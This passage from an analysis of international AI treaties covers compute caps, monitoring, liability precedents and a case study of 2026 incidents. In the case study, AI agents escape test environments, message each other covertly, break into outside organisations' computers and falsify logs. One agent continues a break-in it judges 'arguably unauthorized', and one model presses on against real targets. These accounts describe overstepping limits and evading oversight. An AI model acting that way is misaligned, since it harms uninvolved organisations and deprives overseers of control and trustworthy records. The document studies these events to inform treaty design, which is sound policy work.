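| Conditional pause in the draft treaty | When monitoring shows worrying abilities or behaviour | Continuing the run | When the agency judges it safe |

### Companies that limited themselves

AI companies have tried setting conditional limits on themselves. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It dropped the promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

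The company's leaders still favour a shared limit. The same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. In September Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, told a forum in Washington that "You cannot do safety from second place", the Los Angeles Times reports. These statements fit the trust dilemma, in which each side would stop if it could rely on the others. The speakers also risk little by making them, because nobody has yet offered to meet the condition.

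Both leading companies nevertheless paused some work later in 2026, and neither waited for its rivals. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused training in August and had fully lifted the pause by 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, on 3 September. In late September, days after one of its models escaped onto the internet, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). OpenAI also shelved a model planned for October,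 according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These pauses show that developers can stop when they want to, which weakens any claim that a pause is impractical. But they followed security failures that had already embarrassed the companies, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. We can't infer from them whether a company would stop for a year while its systems were working well and selling. Rivals did not have to pause either. Google announced a new top model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, days after OpenAI's second pause.

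A country that stops alone has the same problem. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A two-week pause would use up about a fifteenth of that lead, whereas a five-year pause would last more than eight times as long as the lead itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Even if the United States and China both stopped, another country would probably take their place within a couple of years. A limit on one company or country can therefore prevent a particular accident, but it only delays the technology until another developer catches up.

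### Who would sign a limit that binds

A development limit avoids the objection because it makes states give up something they want, but that also makes it hard to sign. Suppose a government expects the next generation of AI to bring it $2 trillion, and thinks losing control would cost it $20 trillion. If it puts the risk at 5 per cent, it expects to lose $1 trillion from an accident, which is less than the gain, so it refuses a limit. If it puts the risk at 15 per cent, it expects to lose $3 trillion and signs, as long as it trusts its rivals to comply. It would sign a bare ban on losing control in either case, because the ban would not require it to give up anything.

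Sceptics doubt that any government could trust its rivals enough to accept limits. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, recommends talking to China but signing nothing. R Street fears that honest states would still be bound by limits while others left or cheated. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships by weight. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, then built without restriction, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. After the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Soviet Union secretly built one of the largest germ weapon programmes in history. R Street thinks an AI agreement would be vulnerable to both withdrawal and cheating, since AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage".

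Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that states "will undermine any meaningful international regulatory framework" that holds them back. The paper appeared in the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, which specialises in nuclear strategy. They expect that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They think Beijing favours AI arms control because China is behind and wants to slow everyone else down. They want the United States to deny its adversaries the technology and move "as quickly as possible" instead.

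Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects China to refuse any limit that would stop it from catching up, and probably to break one if it signed. But he does see a shared interest in preventing the release of models that could help terrorists build biological weapons. He wants Washington to tighten export controls until its lead grows from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He thinks China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides, and would comply for fear of being caught.

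These accounts disagree about what Beijing wants, but they are compatible if a state's interest depends on whether it is ahead or behind. A country that is behind gains from a rule that slows the leader and loses from one that preserves the gap. Under the cap of 10²⁴ operations, both countries would have to train far smaller models than they do now, and Scher and his colleagues admit that this "cedes the U.S. technological lead". China might therefore accept a severe cap more readily than a mild one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that China seems increasingly willing to discuss an agreement as it falls behind. McGuire's plan might persuade China to negotiate, but a two-year lead would give the United States less reason to do so.

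Proponents answer that leaders would see things differently if they understood the danger. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist yet. They propose starting with less demanding steps, such as openness about AI projects, and adding restrictions as governments become more worried. Other states could get security guarantees and access to permitted AI for joining, and would face sanctions if they tried to build superintelligence outside the agreement. Connor Leahy, of the campaign group ControlAI, wants the United States and China to monitor each other so that neither builds machines that improve themselves.

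The naval treaty also gives the proponents some support. Its signatories scrapped existing ships that the text listed by name, and largely kept to the battleship limits for more than a decade. Great powers have given up weapons they valued, at least when rivals could see the ships and each power thought the alternative was a ruinous arms race. Neither condition clearly holds for AI. A leader who sees AI as a race to be won, as Trump does, has little reason to accept parity with rivals.

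### What inspectors could see

In its complaint about tonnage, R Street overlooks computing power, which is AI's closest equivalent. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Daley, a Canadian professor who studies AI and diplomacy, thinks such runs are fairly visible, because a developer needs thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power and leaves evidence before the model is finished. Governments could require data centres to keep logs, and chips might one day prove how they were used without revealing the training method.

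Speed of detection matters as much as visibility. Ten thousand H100s running at half their top speed would pass the cap of 10²⁴ operations in about 56 hours. An inspector who came once a month would usually arrive after the run had finished and somebody had copied the model. Inspectors would therefore need continuous monitoring, and states would have to agree beforehand on how to respond to an alarm.

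Monitoring also exposes secrets. To check that a training run stayed below the limit, an inspector might ask how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what the training involves. The answers could reveal how quickly a country can gather computing power, which sites do military work and how a company organises its most valuable process. Chip logs alone might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the logs and learn more from them later with better AI.

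Daley expects these problems to make each other worse. A government that fears spying gives inspectors less data, so the other side is less sure that the government is complying. Opponents of the treaty point to that doubt and demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. Daley recommends designing the monitoring to show only whether a state is complying, and letting the inspected state check what inspectors collected. He doubts that anyone can fully do this against a determined government.

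Measurement can't determine how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither number had a scientific basis. The talks failed, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty still let states test underground, where a ban was hardest to verify. States could likewise agree to an AI treaty that caps only the large training runs everyone can see.

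A cap on the computing power used in training is becoming less effective, because that power is becoming a poorer guide to what a system can do. Some models now solve harder problems by working on them for longer after training, which the cap doesn't limit. A developer could also spread a training run across several companies or countries. Daley still considers it sensible to monitor training for now, as long as states can change what they monitor.

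### How a limit ends

States will want to know when they can resume development. Finke compares eight earlier treaties, from the naval limits of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and finds that none specifies conditions under which its purpose has been met and it lapses. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave. Finke rates possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI by how well each tracks the real danger, how easily states could verify that it had been met, and how much freedom it leaves them.

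| What would relax the limit | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves states free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agreement of every party | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No AI incidents for some time | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint international AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety research and public readiness | High | Medium | Medium |

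A fixed end date for the limit is easy to verify, but companies can use the waiting time to buy chips and lobby against renewal. An absence of incidents is weak evidence that lifting the limit is safe, since safe experience with small systems may not carry over to larger ones, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. Progress in safety research is the condition most closely related to the danger, but experts don't agree on how much would be enough. Finke proposes that states agree on the limit first and work out the conditions for lifting it later.

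Finke recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to put up a major AI data centre. Finke includes this exit mainly in case a country outside the agreement catches up, and would leave it out if there were no such country.

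Drafters should consider what happens if the parties disagree after five years. Finke's plan requires agreement to extend the limit, so a state that wants to resume development can probably wait for the limit to expire. The ban in the October 2025 statement continues until its conditions are met, so that state would have to persuade everyone else. This makes the ban harder to escape by stalling, but a limit that expires is easier to sign.

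A clause could combine a cap, a conditional pause and an expiry date:

- F, a conditional limit: "No Party shall permit a training run above the limit in the annex. Each Party shall declare any run above a tenth of that limit 30 days in advance, and shall allow the secretariat to monitor it continuously. If the system copies itself or leaves its test network without permission, the Party shall stop the run within 24 hours and shall not let it restart until the other Parties agree that the developer has removed the cause. The secretariat shall review the limit every year. This clause shall expire after five years unless the Parties renew it."

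The pause depends on acts that monitors can recognise, so nobody has to agree on when a system has become too capable. The yearly review lets the parties lower the cap as training methods improve. Negotiators could set the first cap slightly above the largest run so far, so that governments could sign without stopping anything they were already doing. In the terms Downs and his colleagues use for treaties, the cap would be shallow at first, because it would require little change in behaviour, and would deepen as developers approached it. Governments would then be most tempted to leave, so they should agree on the inspections and the penalties for leaving while the cap still restricts them little.

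## Deciding whether a state has broken the rule: the incidents of 2026

No treaty on loss of control was in force in 2026, but AI agents from several American companies broke into other organisations' computers that year. The incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic make a good test of draft clauses A to D. Judges applying them would start from the general law on when a state is responsible for breaking an obligation.

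### Responsibility without intent

Under the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state commits a wrongful act when its act or omission breaches an obligation it had at the time. The Commission's commentary says that unless the obligation itself mentions a state of mind, "it is only the act of a State that matters". Under the Genocide Convention, for example, killing counts as genocide only if the killers intend to destroy a group. A ban on losing control of AI would not mention a state of mind, so a state could break it by accident. The ban would therefore have legal effect even if critics are right that it would hardly change what states do.

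A state can also be responsible for failing to act. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and warned nobody. The complaining state doesn't always have to show damage, either. If a treaty obliges states to pass a certain law, a state that doesn't pass it is in breach even if nobody is harmed.

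A government whose AI system escaped would probably plead force majeure, a defence that excuses a state when an unforeseen event prevents it from keeping an obligation. The defence fails if the state helped cause the situation or accepted the risk. A government that let a company test AI agents on hacking tasks would have trouble arguing that it never accepted the risk of a break-in.

Drafters should be careful with the word "prevent" for another reason besides the weaker standard of effort it implies. In 2007, the International Court of Justice held that a state breaks its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. If judges read an AI treaty in the same way, a state would be in breach only if it had been careless and an accident had happened.

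### From an incident to a breach

A tribunal would have to settle four matters:

1. What happened. The judges need to know what the system did, when, and whether anyone tried to stop it. Most of the evidence belongs to the developer.
2. Whose system it was. The developer, the company running the test and the computers may be in three different countries.
3. What the state did wrong. A private company's act normally isn't the state's act unless the state directed it, so the complaint has to be about missing laws or poor supervision.
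4. What the state owes. It has to end the breach and repair the harm, usually by paying.

Many claims would fail at the third step. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper on designing AI agents that obey treaties, points out that private companies have no international liability for the harm they cause, and that states are rarely responsible for harm nobody could foresee. A company might therefore do serious damage abroad without any state owing anything. The paper mentions closing this gap by making states strictly liable, as they already are for objects they launch into space, but warns that negotiating a general regime for AI agents would be slow.

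### The satellite that fell on Canada

On 24 January 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over Canada and scattered debris from its nuclear reactor across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Canada's statement of claim, published with the *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), records that some fragments were radioactive enough to kill. The Soviet Union had given no warning. It did not answer any of Canada's urgent questions in writing until March, and gave the most useful answers only in May.

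Both sides treated the crash as an accident, but that didn't matter under the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), which makes a state "absolutely liable" for damage its space objects cause on the ground. The victim has to show whose object it was and what damage it did, but not that anyone was careless. A state is also liable for objects launched from its territory, even by a private company. It can escape liability only to the extent that the claimant's side caused the damage on purpose or through gross negligence.

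Canada could easily prove the satellite was Soviet, because one fragment had Cyrillic writing on it and Soviet officials admitted the debris was theirs. The search and clean-up had cost nearly C$14 million, but Canada claimed only C$6.04 million because, as Schwartz and Berlin explain in *After the Fall* (1982), it left out staff and equipment costs it would have had anyway. In April 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, half of the claim and about a fifth of the full cost, without expressly admitting liability.

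The treaty probably helped Canada a good deal. Canada also argued that the satellite's mere entry had violated its sovereignty under general international law, but Schwartz and Berlin consider that argument extremely weak. If a year of talks had failed, either side could have demanded a three-member claims commission, though its award would have been binding only if both had agreed to be bound.

### Why nobody claimed after Chernobyl

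No state brought a claim against the Soviet Union for the Chernobyl disaster, which did far more damage abroad. West Germany compensated its own farmers, and Britain restricted the movement and sale of sheep from some upland farms until 2012. The Soviet Union had not joined the treaties on liability for nuclear accidents, so a claimant would have had to rely on general international law. It was unclear whether that law required proof of carelessness. Governments with their own reactors also had reason to avoid setting a precedent that their neighbours could use against them.

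The same could happen after an AI accident. The United States and China both have companies that might cause one, and each might prefer to absorb a loss than establish a rule that it could later have to pay under. States therefore need to agree on liability before they know who will be the first to owe money. A clause modelled on the space treaty might read:

- G, a liability clause: "If an AI system enters computers in another State without permission, the Party where its developer is based and the Party where it was running shall each be liable for all the damage, including the reasonable cost of finding the intrusion and repairing its effects, whether or not anyone was careless."

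The clause mentions the cost of finding the intrusion because an AI agent that copies passwords may damage nothing in the ordinary sense, but the victim still has to search and rebuild its systems. Canada had to argue that radioactive debris had damaged its property by making land unfit for use. Drafters should also think before copying the exception for gross negligence. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, which a government could cite to try to shift the cost to the victims.

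### What the agents did

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running on these models found ways to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet, neither of which the company had allowed. The first message dates from 12 May and the first internet access from 26 May. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on call decided the test could continue.

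After the agents' activity knocked out an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew about. By 8 July, agents had found new ones. The agents were working on 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Some began looking for answers in other people's systems. On 9 July, one broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. From 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

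Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and began stopping the tests. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled. It made its agents' role public on 21 July.

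That disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in some cases as early as April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator, Irregular. The models had instructions to break into a fictional target and no limits on where to look.

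The three models involved reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it, but then decided that it was still in a simulation. It put harmful software on a public site for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The newest, a research model, broke into one company's application but stopped after concluding that the company was real. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and identified all three incidents the next day. It contacted the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed the incidents.

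### Applying the four clauses

Suppose that clauses A to D had bound the United States since before the companies began building these models, and that the annex covered every one of the models. Treaties bind states, so the party in breach would be the United States, not OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Clause and incident | Did the United States breach it? | When could anyone have known? | What would the government have had to do? |
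|---|---|---|---|
| A, Hugging Face | Arguably, from 8 July, when agents got round OpenAI's repairs | OpenAI on 8 July, from its records; other states on 21 July | Make sure that someone noticed and stopped the agents in time |
| A, Anthropic | Probably not, since nobody tried and failed to stop the models | Anthropic in April, from its records; other states on 30 July | Nothing more, on this reading |
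| B, Hugging Face | Yes, by 9 July | OpenAI on 9 July, from its records; other states on 21 July | Keep agents out of other people's computers, by any method |
| B, Anthropic | Yes, in April | Anthropic in April, from its records; other states on 30 July | The same, including during tests run by outside evaluators |
| C, Hugging Face | Yes, from the first day, because no federal law required the precautions | On the first day, by reading American law | Pass the law, then check whether test machines could reach the internet through other servers |
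| C, Anthropic | Yes, for the same reason | On the first day | Pass the law, then have someone test the connection before the models ran |
| D, Hugging Face | Yes, when OpenAI began building the model | At that point, if developers had to declare what they were building | Refuse permission until OpenAI had shown that people could always stop the model |
| D, Anthropic | Yes, when Anthropic began building each of the three models | As above | Refuse permission for all three, including one that Anthropic later sold |

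Whether a state has broken the rule is least certain under Clause A. American lawyers could argue that OpenAI was always able to stop its agents, since it began doing so the day it investigated the alarm, and that it had not noticed them before. Other states would reply that people can't stop what they don't know about, and that the agents had been getting onto the internet for 54 days by then. The failed repair in July is stronger evidence of a loss of control, because OpenAI tried to correct the problem and agents were back online within days. Clause A also forbids states to "allow" a loss of control, and a government that knew nothing could deny having allowed it. Drafters who want a true outcome ban should write that a state is responsible whenever the event occurs.

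Clause B works better, especially for Anthropic. It applies "whoever has ordered it", so the judges would only have to establish that the models entered computers whose owners hadn't agreed. They wouldn't have to decide whether Anthropic's models acted outside their authorisation, which is debatable because the models were instructed to break in and find a piece of information. The date of the first breach is slightly less clear for OpenAI. On 26 June, agents made themselves administrators of one of the company's own servers, which they had permission to use but not to run. A strict reading would count this as the first breach, two weeks before any outsider was affected.

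Under clause C, the government would be in breach even without an incident, so other states could complain before the agents did anything. If the United States had passed a suitable law and enforced it properly, it would have kept clause C even though the agents escaped. The clause requires developers to keep systems off the internet only during "testing", but OpenAI's agents first got online during training, so the fuller version, which covers both, would be safer. Clause C also requires a means of shutdown that the system can't alter. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems and could read credentials for its security monitoring. The company still began shutting the tests down that day, but any shutdown system that relied on those credentials would not have met the standard.

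Clause D would have done the most to prevent both incidents, but it would also have been the most restrictive. Neither company could probably have proved in advance that people would always be able to stop its models, so an honest regulator would have had to refuse permission for commercial products as well as research models.

In Anthropic's case, another country might share the blame. All four clauses apply to systems in a state's "territory", which could mean the country where Anthropic is based or the one where the test machines were. The space treaty avoids this problem by making every state involved in a launch liable for all the damage and letting those states divide the cost afterwards. But a similar treaty for AI would not have covered the damage to Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York, because the space treaty excludes damage to a launching state's own nationals.

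### Does a contained escape count?

OpenAI stopped its agents, and Hugging Face survived. Whether this was a loss of control depends partly on whose control is in question. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control at one level while keeping it at a higher one. OpenAI lost control of what its agents were doing but could still end the tests. Hugging Face had no way to end them and, for a time, did not fully control its own servers.

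The damage was only partly reversible. A company can rebuild a server and replace a password within days, but OpenAI's agents also put some of Hugging Face's private test data on a public page, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy.

A treaty should count contained escapes as breaches but keep the consequences small, such as an explanation and a repair plan. OpenAI itself calls the July incident a "warning shot", and a treaty that excluded such events would apply only once it was too late to learn from them. There is a case for ignoring contained escapes, because they may become common, and a state that is in breach every month will stop taking the treaty seriously or start hiding incidents.

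Drafters should also replace "promptly" with a number. Suppose a state is in breach if its developer hasn't stopped the system and warned the victims within 72 hours of the system's first unauthorised act, whether or not the developer has noticed. The United States would have been in breach over OpenAI's agents by 12 July, three days after the first outside break-in, and over Anthropic's models in April or early May. Even if each Anthropic run ended within hours, the victims heard nothing until late July. Counting from the act would give developers a reason to look for incidents. It would also put some careful states in breach, which is another reason to keep the first consequence of a breach mild.

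### Telling an accident from an attack

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that AI incidents are either accidents during research or deliberate attacks. The July breach was an accident that looked like an attack. Citing Reuters, VOA reports that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, which investigators would normally take as a sign of a human spy. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the Chinese government would have gone at least five days, from 16 to 21 July, without knowing who was responsible.

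What the intruder was looking for is usually the best evidence that an intrusion was an accident. OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a test, which a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to steal. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' written reasoning supports this. In one passage, an agent notes that attacking Hugging Face is "arguably unauthorized" and decides to continue for the sake of its task.

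But OpenAI held those records, and a government that wanted to disguise an attack could arrange for similar ones. It could give an agent a difficult exercise, leave a connection open and make the answers seem to be on an enemy's computers. The agent's reasoning would be genuine, and only the people who designed the exercise would know its purpose. Investigators would have to look at who chose the task and the network settings, and whether anyone had ignored earlier alarms.

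OpenAI commissioned two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to another article in Fortune (2026). That period leaves out the warnings of May and June, which would matter most to a state trying to prove carelessness or intent. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, but a foreign government cannot do this unless a treaty gives it the power.

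A government's response to questions is also useful evidence, though not conclusive. Suppose that one in ten intrusions by foreign AI agents is a disguised attack, and that 80 per cent of governments would open the developer's records after a real accident, but only 20 per cent after an attack. If a government opens them, the chance that the intrusion was an attack falls to about 3 per cent. If it refuses, the chance rises to about 31 per cent, so an accident is still more likely. Governments have innocent reasons for secrecy, and may suspect the investigators. Schwartz and Berlin mention that the Soviet Union may have feared that Canada's search for debris was partly an attempt to study the satellite.

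Strict liability reduces this problem. Under clause G, the victim gets the same compensation for an accident as for an attack, so it can claim before anyone has worked out the motive. It still has to show where the system came from, which is much harder for an AI agent than for a satellite with Cyrillic writing on it. Intent would matter only for more serious responses, such as sanctions, and a state considering those should have to wait for an investigation.

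### When payment comes too late

Compensation under the space treaty is meant to restore victims to the condition they would have been in without the damage. Canada could search its territory and remove the debris, but nobody could do the equivalent if an AI system had copied itself to thousands of unknown computers or killed people. Collecting money is slow even when repair is possible. Albania, for example, did not settle Britain's claim over the mines until the 1990s. A fine may also do little to deter a state, particularly one racing a rival.

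Judges therefore need the power to act before irreversible harm happens. One old precedent is the Trail Smelter arbitration, over Canadian fumes that damaged crops in the state of Washington. The tribunal awarded compensation and also set rules for running the smelter in future. Schwartz and Berlin describe an even closer precedent, a Swiss case from around 1900. The canton of Solothurn complained that stray bullets from a shooting range in neighbouring Aargau endangered its people. The Swiss Federal Court stopped the shooting until Aargau had taken adequate precautions, but rejected Solothurn's demand to remove all danger.

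An AI treaty could give a tribunal the same power to suspend one kind of test until the developer fixes a known fault. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so the treaty would have to create the tribunal and make its orders binding. The tribunal would also have to work much faster than courts usually do. In the OpenAI case, only two weeks passed between the alert on 27 June and the break-in at Hugging Face.
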